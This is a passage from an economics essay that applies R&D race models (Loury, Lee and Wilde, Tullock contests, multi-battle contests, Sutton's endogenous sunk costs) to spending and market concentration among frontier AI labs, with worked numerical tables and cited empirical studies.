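The overspending depends on the loser getting nothing. *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (Doraszelski, 2008) compares two identical firms in a race of Lee and Wilde's type with the same two firms colluding. In a numerical example where the winner takes everything, each racing firm puts in about twice as much research effort as a colluding firm. If the loser can instead copy the discovery at once and earn as much as the winner, each racing firm puts in only a little over half as much effort as a colluding firm.

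Doraszelski proves that the outcome depends on whether the loser's payoff is below or above *v*, the value of staying in the race. If it is below *v*, each firm's progress hurts its rival and both overspend. If it is above *v*, each firm would gain from the other finishing, and the race becomes a waiting game. The table applies this result to two labs, with the same $240 billion divided differently in each row. If the labs cooperated, each would spend $9 billion a year in every row.

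| Winner's payoff, loser's payoff | Each racing lab spends per year | Total expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| $240 billion, 0 | $69 billion | $148 billion |
| $200 billion, $40 billion | $34 billion | $167 billion |
| $150 billion, $90 billion | $9 billion | $180 billion |
| $120 billion, $120 billion | $3 billion | $172 billion |

In the third row the winner still earns $60 billion more than the loser, yet the labs spend exactly what a cartel would. A Tullock contest with the same prize gap would be wasteful, because spending would only change who wins. In a patent race, spending also makes both labs' payoffs arrive sooner, so some rivalry benefits them.

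Labs in a race can also spend too little from society's point of view, even when they spend too much from their own. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) find in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* that competition in research raises the level of innovation, "possibly beyond the socially optimal level". In their analysis, however, competition between sellers of existing products reduces innovation compared with monopoly.

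Whether racing labs spend more than is best for society depends on the discovery's total benefit to society, including the labs. In the winner-take-all example with two labs, racing is better for society than cooperation if that benefit exceeds about $610 billion, or two and a half times the prize. Above about $1.5 trillion, even racing labs spend too little. The thresholds are high because the extra spending only brings the discovery forward by about 13 months. These figures leave out any harm from the technology.

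Discoveries often benefit others more than their makers. Doraszelski cites case studies of 17 industrial innovations from the 1970s in which the median annual return was 56% for society and 25% for the innovator. These are rates of return, so they do not show how many times larger the total benefit was than the prize. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, fitted a model of economic growth to data on research and profit margins and concluded that economies typically invest too little in research, except in some cases where duplication is strong. Their result concerns research as a whole and may not apply to a few heavily funded labs pursuing similar models, where duplication could be strong.

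### A patent race as a Tullock contest

Baye and Hoppe (2003), in *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*, identify conditions under which a patent race and a Tullock contest are the same game, so that results about one carry over to the other. In Loury's model with a discount rate of zero, the expected prize is *V* × *h*/(*h* + *a*). If each lab's hazard rate is proportional to its outlay raised to the power *r*, this equals the prize multiplied by Tullock's formula for the chance of winning. The square root in the example corresponds to a decisiveness *r* of 0.5.

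Even at a discount rate of 10%, the two models give similar budgets when several labs compete, because the race is too short for discounting to matter much. With two, three and four labs, Tullock's formula gives budgets of $30 billion, $26.7 billion and $22.5 billion per lab, while Loury's model gives $29.8 billion, $25.8 billion and $21.7 billion. The results differ greatly for a lone lab, which can win Tullock's prize with a tiny budget but spends $18.4 billion in Loury's model to get the prize sooner. Getting the prize sooner raises its present value, an effect that Tullock's model omits because its prize is fixed.

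The equivalence does not extend to Lee and Wilde's model, where a rival's speed also affects how long a lab has to pay. Tullock's result that more labs mean a smaller budget for each therefore depends on labs committing their money in advance. Lee and Wilde's model fits better when a lab can adjust its spending every month, and it predicts that each lab spends more when there are more labs.

The *r* in this comparison also differs from the one derived earlier from scaling laws. Here it measures how much faster research goes when a lab spends more. The earlier *r* also depended on how readily customers switch to a better model. A lab could face strong diminishing returns in research and still operate in a market where a small lead attracts most of the sales.

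### Racing without a finish line

AI labs do not compete for a single discovery, and no patent shuts out the labs that come second. According to Reinganum, the basic models assume that the firms are identical and that the first to invent takes the whole reward. Lee calls the fixed reward and the winner-gets-all rule "clearly unrealistic" even for ordinary industrial research, because the value of a discovery depends on demand and on how much the firm produces.

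The closest thing to a finish line in AI would be a system that takes over AI research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs racing from a system that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The labs divide a commercial prize according to their relative arrival dates, so a lab loses less by finishing a month behind than by finishing a year behind.

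Gan assumes, as in the square-root example, that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability. Halving the share of compute that goes to research then delays arrival from 18 months to 22, or by 23%. In the hazard-rate example, halving a lab's spending lengthens its average wait by 41%. The delay is proportionally smaller in Gan's example because the lab's total compute keeps growing, so a slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages. These are illustrative assumptions rather than estimates, but they show that the effect of a budget cut depends on whether total compute is growing.

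Progress in AI is cumulative, but the models of Loury and of Lee and Wilde leave this out. In them, a lab that has already spent $200 billion is no closer to success than one that starts today with the same current budget. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, success depends on accumulated experience, and even a small head start can be enough to keep a rival out. Fudenberg and Koh model a race in which technology also builds up over time, with the risk of a disaster that would hit every firm.

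Ideas leak between labs too, through publications, departing staff and the models themselves. Gan shows that if every lab published its findings at once, none could get ahead and the contest would disappear, though actual releases come late and leave much out. Partial leakage moves the labs down the table of payoffs, towards lower spending, but it need not end investment. Bessen and Maskin point out that software, computers and semiconductors were among the most innovative industries of the forty years before their paper, despite weak patents and rapid imitation.

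The hardest assumption to defend is that the race ends. When one lab releases the best model, its rivals keep their researchers and chips and start on the next one. Two labs that each spend $69 billion a year would therefore keep spending a combined $138 billion a year instead of stopping after seven months. Each discovery would also cut short the profit from the previous one. If a new winner emerged every seven months on average, a lead that earned $100 billion a year would be worth only $57 billion. It would have to earn $422 billion a year to be worth the $240 billion assumed in the example.

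## Head starts, catching up and dropping out

In the patent races of Loury and of Lee and Wilde, all firms start level and past spending gives no advantage. AI labs, however, begin each new model from unequal positions. A lab may have a head start in data, methods and partly trained models, which puts it closer to the goal before the current round of spending begins. It may commit its money first, so rivals must respond to a budget it can no longer change. Or it may already have customers who are slow to leave. People call each of these a first-mover advantage, but they affect training budgets differently.

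Tullock's contest with *r* = 1 shows the effect of committing money first. Suppose winning is worth $200 billion to lab A and $100 billion to lab B, and one lab sees the other's budget before choosing its own.

| Who commits first | A spends | B spends | A's expected profit | B's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $44.4 billion | $22.2 billion | $88.9 billion | $11.1 billion |
| A | $100 billion | 0 | $100 billion | 0 |
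| B | $37.5 billion | $12.5 billion | $112.5 billion | $12.5 billion |

If A commits first, it spends just enough to make B give up. This preemption raises A's profit, but it also raises total spending by half. Both labs do better if B, the weaker one, commits first, because B then chooses a modest budget and A has less reason to spend heavily in reply. If the two prizes are equal, it makes no difference who commits first, and each lab spends a quarter of the prize. Commitment has an effect only if it is irreversible, so a chip order that the lab can cancel does not count.

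### Why a small lead can end a race

A head start can end a race without any extra spending. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, two firms do research at a fixed pace, and a firm's hazard rate, its chance of making the discovery at any given moment, rises with the time it has spent on research. One firm could profit alone, but both would expect a loss if neither ever quit. Firm A starts slightly earlier, so it is the first to reach the point where it would expect to profit from continuing even if B stayed in the race. B would still expect a loss at that point and would leave. A therefore has no reason to quit earlier, and B, foreseeing this, never starts. This holds however short the head start is, even if B's chance of making the discovery first is almost as good as A's.

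The result holds only if the market cannot support both firms, B cannot overtake A in accumulated research, and neither firm can commit in advance to continuing whatever happens. If B could make that commitment, it could drive out A despite being behind.

A short race between two labs for $100 billion shows when a lead is decisive. In each round, the labs simultaneously choose whether to stand still, take one step for $10 billion, or take two steps for $30 billion. The first to reach the finish wins. If both reach it in the same round, the lab that has gone further wins, and a coin toss settles a tie. The table applies the paper's method to the starting position in each row.

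| Steps left (A, B) | What the labs do | Expected total spending | Expected profit (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | Both sprint | $60 billion | $20 billion, $20 billion |
| 1, 2 | A sprints 40% of the time, otherwise takes one step; B sprints 40% of the time, otherwise quits | $30 billion | $70 billion, 0 |
| 1, 3 | B quits, A takes one step | $10 billion | $90 billion, 0 |
| 2, 2 | Both sprint | $60 billion | $20 billion, $20 billion |
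| 2, 3 | B quits, A takes one step at a time | $20 billion | $80 billion, 0 |
| 3, 3 | Each sprints about 85% of the time | $100 billion | 0, 0 |

When A has two steps left and B has three, B quits. B could draw level by sprinting while A takes a single step, but that would cost $30 billion and lead to a tied finish worth only $20 billion. When A is one step from the end, B sometimes sprints because it has only one sprint left to pay for.

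A lead reduces spending once one lab has it, but labs may spend heavily to get it. If two labs both start three steps from the finish, whichever moves ahead first has nearly won, and in the symmetric equilibrium their combined spending equals the full value of the prize on average. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* describes the typical path as a burst of research followed by a monopoly.

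Doubling the prize to $200 billion would do little to keep a lab competing once it has fallen behind. With two steps left for A and three for B, B would try to catch up about one time in twelve. A lab two steps behind would still quit. Secrecy matters more than the size of the prize, because B can draw level only if A does not see B's effort in time to respond. If the rounds were half as long and the steps half as large, B would compete only when it was within half a step of A. Trailing labs should therefore give up sooner when labs learn quickly about each other's progress.

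Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, reach a similar result when the players know the value of their research. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and competition affects its pace only in the first stage, if at all. Who wins depends on each side's distance from the finish, the value it puts on the prize, its patience and its efficiency, so a well-funded lab with an older model may still make its rival give up.

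In these models, a lab with a secure lead slows to the pace it would choose alone. The leading AI labs are instead multiplying their compute budgets each year, so either they do not regard their leads as secure or they have other reasons to spend, such as growing demand.

### Luck and leapfrogging

The race lasts longer if a lab that is behind can overtake the leader. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* adds a preliminary discovery that each firm must make before starting the final stage. A lab with less experience may make that discovery first by luck and become the favourite, and the former leader may then have to drop out. This gives the laggard a reason to continue through the first stage, even if the whole race could never be profitable for two labs. The laggard would drop out if it had some chance of winning but no chance of becoming the favourite.

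In *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), luck affects progress throughout the race, and the competitors respond to each other as it unfolds. The leader makes more effort than the follower, and effort rises as the gap narrows. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) describes an early version in which a firm wins by getting a set number of stages ahead. Once one firm leads, both cut their effort sharply, but neither stops until the race is over. In a version with a fixed finishing line, firms try hardest when they are close together and have few stages left. As in Tullock's contest, total spending is highest when the competitors are evenly matched.

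### Model generations as battles

Successive generations of models resemble a series of battles, in which a lab can lose one and win the next. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, study two equal rivals who fight such a series for one final prize. They prove that the rivals' expected total spending is always less than the prize if some finite run of victories can settle the contest. With Tullock's formula for each battle, rent dissipation is below

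1 − (½ − *r*/4)^*L*

where *L* is the smallest number of battles that can produce a winner. The term in brackets is the fraction of a battle's value that each of two equal rivals keeps as expected profit. At *r* = 1 it is a quarter, so a best-of-three contest, which can end after two battles, must use up less than 94% of the prize.

In a best-of-three contest between two labs, A and B, spending falls once one lab takes the lead. Suppose the prize is $100 billion and each battle is a Tullock contest with *r* = 1. A deciding third battle is worth an expected $25 billion to each lab after subtracting its spending. If A has won the first battle, it has $75 billion at stake in the second, because winning would give it $100 billion and losing would leave it with the $25 billion expected from the third. B has only $25 billion at stake, because winning would merely take it to the third battle. The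 two labs spend $18.8 billion on the second battle, including $4.7 billion by B, compared with $32.8 billion on the first and $50 billion on a third if it takes place.

In what economists call the discouragement effect, the loser of the first battle spends less on the second because it has little left to gain, so the winner can spend less too. Three times out of four, A wins the second battle as well, and the expensive decider isn't needed.

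| What a lab must do to win the $100 billion | Expected total spending |
|---|---|
| Win one battle | $50 billion |
| Win a best-of-three | $64 billion |
| Win a best-of-five | $64 billion |
| Win two battles in a row | $68 billion |
| Win three battles in a row | $78 billion |

Total spending is no higher in a best-of-five contest than in a best-of-three, even though the contest can last longer. Deng and colleagues show that spending stays well below the value of the prize however long a best-of series is. An early win in such a series counts until the end, because only the number of victories matters. If a lab must instead win several battles in a row, one defeat wipes out its lead. The lab that is behind can therefore always hope to catch up, and total spending approaches the full value of the prize as the required run gets longer.

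Deng and colleagues find the same near-total spending when outside shocks keep reopening the contest. They prove that this result depends on the lead being likely to change hands, so that each rival passes through a position where it expects to gain almost nothing. Their examples include Nokia and Kodak, which lost their dominance when smartphones and digital cameras changed what customers wanted.

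The theorem implies that if data, methods and customers from one generation help an AI lab win the next, an early victory should discourage rivals and reduce the share of the prize that labs spend. Labs will spend a larger share if each new training method makes old advantages obsolete. But a lasting lead also makes the prize larger, as the decay rates discussed earlier imply, so total spending in dollars could still rise.

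The theorem covers two equal players and values of *r* up to 1. Only the lowest of the rough estimates of *r* for AI falls within that range. In the three-step race, where a sprint always beats a single step, luck left no lab with a profit, and the labs spent the full value of the prize. The model also awards nothing until the end, whereas AI labs earn revenue from each generation. Earlier research that Deng and colleagues cite finds that such intermediate prizes weaken discouragement, because a lab that is unlikely to lead in the long run still has a reason to win the next round.

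### An incumbent with profits to protect

In a 1982 paper on preemptive patenting, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued that an incumbent would outspend a newcomer because winning is worth more to it. Suppose an established search company is worth $240 billion if it develops a better assistant before a newer AI lab does. If the lab does so first, the two share the market, and the search company is worth $80 billion and the lab $100 billion. Together they are worth less than $240 billion because competition lowers prices. The search company would pay up to $160 billion to win, while the lab would pay at most $100 billion. If the higher spender is certain to win, the search company can keep its monopoly by spending slightly over $100 billion.

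Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, reaches the opposite conclusion when the timing of the discovery is uncertain. The incumbent invests less than the challenger and makes the discovery less often, because it keeps earning its old profit until someone succeeds, and its own success would end that profit. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, calls this the replacement effect and traces it to Kenneth Arrow's 1962 work.

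The two arguments can be combined in the Lee and Wilde-style race from the previous section, with the same discount rate and hazard formula. Suppose the search company earns $20 billion a year from its existing business until someone makes the discovery.

| Situation | Search company spends per year | Newer lab spends per year |
|---|---|---|
| Search company has no rival | $1.5 billion | none |
| Newer lab has no rival | none | $16 billion |
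| Race in which the winner gets $240 billion and the loser nothing | $59 billion | $67 billion |
| Race in which the search company's success is worth $240 billion, and the lab's leaves them with $80 billion and $100 billion | $21 billion | $14 billion |

Which firm spends more depends on how much of the old business survives, as well as on uncertainty. In the third row, the new product makes the old one worthless whoever invents it, and the search company spends less than the lab. Economists call such an innovation drastic. In the fourth row, part of the old business survives, and the search company spends more because winning also keeps a competitor out. Reinganum's result therefore requires both an uncertain date of discovery and an innovation that is drastic, or close to it. Gilbert and Newbery disputed the role of uncertainty. According to Vickers, they attributed the conflicting results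 to different assumptions about who moves first. He concluded that no such assumption was entirely satisfactory in models where firms choose their research budgets only once.

In AI, which firm has more reason to spend depends on how much of the search business would survive a rival's better assistant. If people stopped using search pages, the newer lab would have more to gain from speed. If they kept using them for shopping and other searches that attract advertising, the search company would have more reason to outspend the lab. Alphabet's large budget does not show which case applies, because the same data centres also serve cloud customers. The table also shows that a challenger can affect an incumbent's budget more than the replacement effect does. If the innovation is drastic, the challenger's arrival raises the search company's spending from $1.5 billion to $59 billion a year.

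The incumbent may not need to win the race if it can buy the result. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, shows that preemptive patenting disappears when firms can sell their patents. An entrant that is better at research then wins the race, and either firm may buy the other's patent. In AI, a licence or an acquisition could serve the same purpose if regulators allowed it.

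Reinganum finds that, over a sequence of innovations, each leader has temporary monopoly power until a more inventive challenger replaces it as leader. Vickers's thesis suggests that this pattern depends on how firms compete for customers. In his model, intense competition between products can let one firm become steadily more dominant, while milder competition can make the lead alternate. A price war between labs would therefore not necessarily prevent one of them from keeping a lasting lead.

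### Waiting for better information

The models so far leave out that a lab may have reason to delay because it will soon know more about the prize. Suppose a lab can spend $60 billion on a model that will be worth either $120 billion or $20 billion, with equal probability. If it invests now, it expects a profit of $10 billion. If it can learn the value by waiting a year, it will invest only in the good case, for an expected profit worth about $27 billion today at a discount rate of 10%. The extra $17 billion is the option value of waiting.

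A rival reduces the value of waiting because it may take the prize first. In this example, the lab should invest now only if it thinks the chance of losing the prize during the year is above 63%. Fear of preemption can therefore lead firms to make investments that no firm would make without rivals.

Competition can also delay investment. Helen Weeds's *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (2002) models two firms that can each start a research project of uncertain value. In some cases one firm invests early to preempt the other, while in others both wait longer than a lone firm would because each expects its own investment to set off a race. Frontier labs are already racing, so preemption looks more relevant to their overall budgets. Strategic delay could still apply to a costly new line of research that no lab has yet pursued at scale.

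### Disk drives, drugs and microprocessors

Earlier industries give some evidence on which of these incentives matter in practice. In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (1997), Josh Lerner studied disk drive makers from 1971 to 1988 and found that firms behind the leader were more likely than the leader to improve their drives. That fits the replacement effect better than discouragement, although firms that had given up entirely would no longer be in the market to study.

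Mitsuru Igami (2017) separated the motives in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, a study of the industry's move to smaller drives between 1981 and 1998. Established firms had lower innovation costs than entrants and a strong motive to preempt them, but still moved more slowly. Igami estimated that their reluctance to compete with their own older products explained at least 57% of the difference in innovation. Both forces in the search company example were therefore present, and the replacement effect was stronger. His estimate depends on a model of what firms expected to earn, since nobody can observe those expectations directly.

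Drug companies behaved less like racers. In *Racing to Invest?* (1994), Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson examined individual research programmes at ten large companies. A company's spending on a programme was only weakly related to its rivals' spending, and it tended to succeed when they did. This suggests that companies learned from each other and followed the same scientific opportunities. AI budgets that rise together could likewise reflect a shared belief that larger models will be profitable, rather than a response to rivals.

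In microprocessors, competition may have slowed innovation slightly. Ronald Goettler and Brett Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, estimated that product quality would have improved 4.2% faster if Intel had not faced AMD, its main rival, but that consumers would still have been $12 billion a year worse off because of higher prices. Computers last for years, so Intel had to improve its chips to persuade its own past customers to upgrade. A lab that sells each token separately lacks that motive, so the result may not carry over to AI.

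Gilbert reviews the wider evidence and finds little support for the idea that monopoly promotes new products, and some evidence that competition does. He also finds that studies often disagree because they ignore differences between markets, such as how well inventors can keep out imitators.

### Whether AI leads are closing

Labs that fall behind in AI have so far stayed fairly close. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best model with freely downloadable weights was about three months behind the best public closed models, and the best American open-weight model was about six months behind. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI put the open-weight lag at six to seven months in October 2026. These gaps are short enough that a lab that is behind can hope to catch up, at least with the models that leading labs have released.

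Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, find a similar pattern on LM Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the leading and tenth-ranked models fell by 53%, and the gap between the leading and fiftieth-ranked models fell by 66%. Part of this may be because the list of models grew, since a longer list tends to have more models near the top. But the number of developers within 100 rating points of the leader also grew 2.4-fold. A 100-point lead means voters prefer the leader's answer about 64% of the time.

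Raman and colleagues also found that if a developer was ten points further behind its best rival in one category, such as coding, its next model tended to gain 4.8 points more in that category. The relationship was strongest for weaker models. This shows that developers repaired their relative weaknesses, which does not necessarily mean that weak labs caught up overall. Developers also kept some distinct strengths, so close leaderboard scores do not mean that customers see the models as interchangeable.

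Use has also spread out among developers. On OpenRouter, the effective number of developers, which gives more weight to those with larger shares, grew 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. But that measure is based on tokens, and Zhang and colleagues found that revenue was much more concentrated.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, explain why very large differences in spending might produce small differences in performance. They compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with one whose budget starts at $1,000 and grows about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit equally from better chips and algorithms. They measure performance by how well a model predicts text, which improves by smaller and smaller amounts as compute grows. With their figures, the performance gap is widest after a little over three years. After ten years the richer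 developer is spending more than 300,000 times as much, but the gap has shrunk by more than half from its peak.

That forecast assumes that both developers train their models on the same kind of human text. Gundlach and colleagues doubt it will hold if models learn new skills through trial and error or from data they generate themselves, as frontier models increasingly do. Their evidence from real models is also mixed, since models within a fixed price range have moved closer to the best, but models of a fixed size may not have. Small differences in how well models predict text could still matter to buyers who pay for the best answers.

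Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) casts more doubt on whether labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up. These smaller labs can invent more efficient methods, but the leaders have more compute for experiments and can pay more for researchers. Smaller labs can also copy the leaders' discoveries, as several did within months of OpenAI's first reasoning model. But they still have to work out the details and train a new model, and the leaders can copy their discoveries too.

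The most useful shortcut is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Epoch AI guesses that it reduces the compute a laggard needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so a leader can protect its head start by keeping its best model private or selling it only to selected customers, though it loses some revenue by doing so.

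Leads could start to widen if AI takes over more of the research. A lab with more chips can run more copies of its best model to do research, and a better model should make each copy more productive. In April 2026 Epoch AI described the benefit as perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. The leading lab could then extend its lead even if the ratio of the labs' compute budgets stayed the same.

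Faster research could also make a lead of the same length more valuable. At the recent pace of 1.03 standard deviations a year, a three-month lag is about a quarter of a standard deviation. In Zhang and colleagues' demand model, a leader with that advantage would outsell an otherwise identical rival at the same price by two to one. If progress became twice as fast and the lag stayed at three months, the ratio would be four to one.

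## How many labs can afford to stay at the frontier

The models so far treat the number of labs as fixed. In practice, investors can found new labs, and some will keep doing so until they expect the next one to lose money. Economists call this free entry.

New entrants can eliminate much of the profit that a fixed number of rivals would have kept. In Tullock's contest with *r* = 1, three labs competing for a $300 billion prize would each expect to keep $33.3 billion after training costs. Suppose each must also spend $10 billion on a team and equipment before competing. The three would still keep $70 billion between them, which attracts others. A fifth lab enters because it expects to gain $12 billion from the contest, while a sixth would expect only $8.3 billion, less than the cost of entry, and stays out. The five labs spend $240 billion on training and $50 billion on entry, leaving $10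 billion of profit between them.

If a sixth lab misjudges the market and enters, every lab expects to lose $1.7 billion overall. None of them leaves, because the $10 billion is sunk and competing still brings in an expected $8.3 billion. The field can therefore stay overcrowded even when every lab behaves sensibly.

Duvall and Ford (2001), in *Changing Industry Structure*, apply the same reasoning to firms that sell a product. Firms first decide whether to pay a fixed cost to enter, then choose how much to sell. If customers spend a total of *S* and *n* identical firms share the market, each earns *S*/*n*² before subtracting the fixed cost. Profit per firm falls with the square of *n* because a new firm both takes customers and lowers prices. With a fixed cost of *K*, the market has room for

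*n* = √(*S* / *K*)

firms, rounded down. A market of $90 billion supports three firms at a fixed cost of $10 billion each, and it has to grow to $360 billion to support six.

The more intensely firms compete on price, the fewer the market can support. In the extreme case where any two firms would cut prices to marginal cost, neither could recover its fixed cost, so only one enters and charges a monopoly price. Duvall and Ford conclude that high concentration, which regulators usually treat as a sign of weak competition, can result from intense price competition.

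### Larger markets and larger budgets

In that calculation, technology sets the fixed cost, but AI labs choose how much to spend, and a lab that spends more gets a better model. In his 1991 book *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, the economist John Sutton called such spending an endogenous sunk cost, meaning one that firms choose in order to make buyers willing to pay more. When the market grows, a better product earns its maker more, so firms raise their budgets. The higher cost of keeping up can then absorb the revenue that would have supported another firm.

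In Sutton's main example, firms enter, then choose their quality, and finally choose how much to sell. Buyers pick the product with the most quality per dollar, so a product with twice the quality can sell at twice the price. Let *b* be the percentage by which a firm must raise its fixed spending to improve quality by 1%. (It is unrelated to the *b* in the scaling law.)

A firm's profit margin in this model, as a fraction of its price, equals its market share. Its profit before fixed spending is therefore *S* times the square of its share. With three equal firms, a firm that makes its product 1% better than the others' raises its share by 1.33% of its current value and its profit before fixed spending by twice that, or 2.67%. For *n* firms the gain in profit is 2(*n* − 1)²/*n* percent, and the improvement costs *b* percent more fixed spending. Free entry makes the profit and the fixed spending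 equal, so the two percentages must match:

2(*n* − 1)² / *n* = *b*

Market size, *S*, does not appear in the equation. It affects only the budgets, which are *S*/*n*² for each firm and *S*/*n* in total. The equation is exact only when the basic cost of setting up a firm is small compared with what the firm spends on quality, as in a very large market.

| *b* | How much more buyers will pay if a lab doubles its budget | Labs | Each lab's budget if revenue is $300 billion | Each lab's budget if revenue is $600 billion | Share of revenue spent by all labs |
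|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2 | $75 billion | $150 billion | 1/2 |
| 2.67 | 30% | 3 | $33.3 billion | $66.7 billion | 1/3 |
| 4.5 | 17% | 4 | $18.8 billion | $37.5 billion | 1/4 |
| 6.4 | 11% | 5 | $12 billion | $24 billion | 1/5 |

In Sutton's example, doubling expected revenue doubles every lab's budget and adds no labs. If technology had fixed the cost of competing at $33.3 billion, doubling expected revenue from $300 billion to $600 billion would have let a fourth lab enter and left each budget unchanged. Cheaper chips do not add labs in the example either, because each lab spends the same amount and buys more compute.

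Labs can keep some profit when *b* falls between the values in the table. With *b* = 4 and total revenue of $300 billion, three labs each spend $22.2 billion on quality and keep $11.1 billion in profit. If an identical fourth lab entered, each would earn $18.8 billion before spending $21.1 billion on quality, and so lose $2.3 billion. The fourth lab therefore has no reason to enter.

The number of firms can fall as a market grows. Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, work through a case in which firms begin to compete on quality once the market reaches a certain size. If it then grows fourfold, their formulas imply that the number of firms drops from about 3.2 to 2.7 (the model allows fractions) and prices rise by 8%. But quality almost doubles, so buyers get over 80% more quality per dollar. So a fall in the number of labs would not by itself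 show that customers were worse off.

Evidence from other industries broadly supports the theory. Sutton compared twenty food and drink markets in six countries, where the main spending of this kind is advertising. In *Innovation and Market Structure*, Marín Uribe and Siotis (2002) tested his predictions for research spending in narrowly defined chemical markets and found strong support.

### Concentration as a result

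A contest model takes the number of labs as given and predicts what they spend. Sutton's theory predicts both the number of labs and their spending from how much spending improves quality and how strongly buyers respond to quality. Seeing three labs with enormous budgets is therefore not enough to conclude that the small number of labs caused the high spending. Splitting one lab in two might not last either, because four labs would lose money in a market with room for only three.

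The two approaches also differ in how spending changes with the number of labs. Going from two labs to five raises total spending from 50% to 80% of the prize in Tullock's contest with *r* = 1, but lowers it from 50% to 20% of the market's revenue in Sutton's example. In Sutton's market, more firms mean lower prices and so less profit to spend, whereas the prize in a contest stays the same however many labs compete.

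*Entry games and free entry equilibria* (Polo, 2019) models a market in which firms earn a constant profit per sale and Tullock's formula divides the customers among them. If the formula's exponent *r* is 1 or less, the number of firms grows without limit as the market grows. If *r* is between 1 and 2, the number never exceeds *r*/(*r* − 1). The table applies this result to labs that each pay $10 billion to enter and then spend equal amounts on training. Total market profit is measured before subtracting entry and training costs.

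| Decisiveness *r* | Labs if total profit is $300 billion | Labs if total profit is $3 trillion | Most labs possible at any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 37 | no limit |
| 1 | 5 | 17 | no limit |
| 1.2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 1.4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The earlier rough estimates of *r* for AI fall on both sides of the dividing line. Allowing for training becoming cheaper each year gives values of 1.2 to 1.4, which imply that at most three to five labs can stay in the race, even if the market grows tenfold. Also allowing for customers who are slow to switch lowers the values to 0.8 to 0.9, which imply no limit on the number of labs.

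### Many developers, few large earners

The OECD counted 47 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. The number of text models in use rose from 22 to 453 over the same period. The OECD also found that the number of developers with a model offering the highest quality available at its price rose from two to eight in three years.

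That last count includes labs with cheap models of modest quality, as long as nothing better sells for the same price. Far fewer labs compete to make the most capable model. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and possibly xAI.

Revenue is also much more concentrated than the number of developers suggests. The OECD calls the market "highly oligopolistic" but finds data on market shares hard to get. The best available evidence comes from OpenRouter, where revenue was about as concentrated as if three labs had split it equally. The industry as a whole could be quite different.

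These numbers fit Sutton's theory. As the market has grown, the leading labs have multiplied their budgets, and a small group still earns most of the revenue on OpenRouter. OpenAI's revenue and compute spending have both roughly tripled each year, so the ratio between them has stayed close to constant, as the theory predicts. But a contest model with a growing prize also predicts that budgets will rise in proportion to the prize, and three years is too short to show that the number of leading labs has stopped growing.

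Labs' spending fits Sutton's formula only if they are budgeting for a much larger market. If three equal labs broke even, each would spend a third of its revenue on quality, but OpenAI spent $8.3 billion on research compute in 2025, nearly two thirds of its revenue. Under the formula, that would be the right budget for one of three labs in a $75 billion market. If the market doesn't reach the size that labs expect, the formula implies that all of them will lose money.

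### Specialists and cheap imitators

More labs can survive if different customers want different models. In *Technology and Market Structure* (1998), Sutton extended his theory to research, using a parameter called alpha to measure how much a firm can gain by outspending its rivals on research. Alpha is low when research for one group of customers is of little use in serving another. *Technological concentrations*, a review of the book in Times Higher Education, praises the theory but finds that Sutton has trouble fitting it to messy evidence.

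Suppose a $300 billion market is made up of three $100 billion markets, for coding, video and scientific work, and *b* is 2.67 in each. If research in one is useless in the others, each market supports three specialist labs with budgets of $11.1 billion, or nine labs in all. If one general model can serve every customer, a lab can use the same research across the whole market, which then supports three labs spending $33.3 billion each. Total spending is $100 billion either way. A specialist facing three general labs would have to match a budget three times its own, unless its narrower focus made up the difference.

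The leading labs sell general models for all these uses, which suggests that much of their research for one use also helps with the others. Specialists have a better chance where customers care less about capability, such as when they ask trivia questions.

Freely downloadable models let a firm enter without paying for frontier training. The OECD finds that they have lowered entry costs and put pressure on established labs' prices. Its quality-adjusted index of model prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Lower entry costs help explain how the number of developers could rise fivefold without a similar rise in the number of frontier labs.

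Cheap imitation may reduce the number of frontier labs. If imitators force prices down, frontier labs earn smaller margins, and fewer of them can cover a given training budget. If labs cut their budgets in response, the same number might survive with slower progress. Polo describes a market in which a few strong firms coexist with many small, identical ones that just break even. When a strong firm becomes more efficient, it expands and some small firms leave, but total output and the other strong firms' profits stay the same. Counting small developers in such a market would therefore be a poor way to estimate how many labs can pay for frontier training.

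### The dispute over natural monopoly

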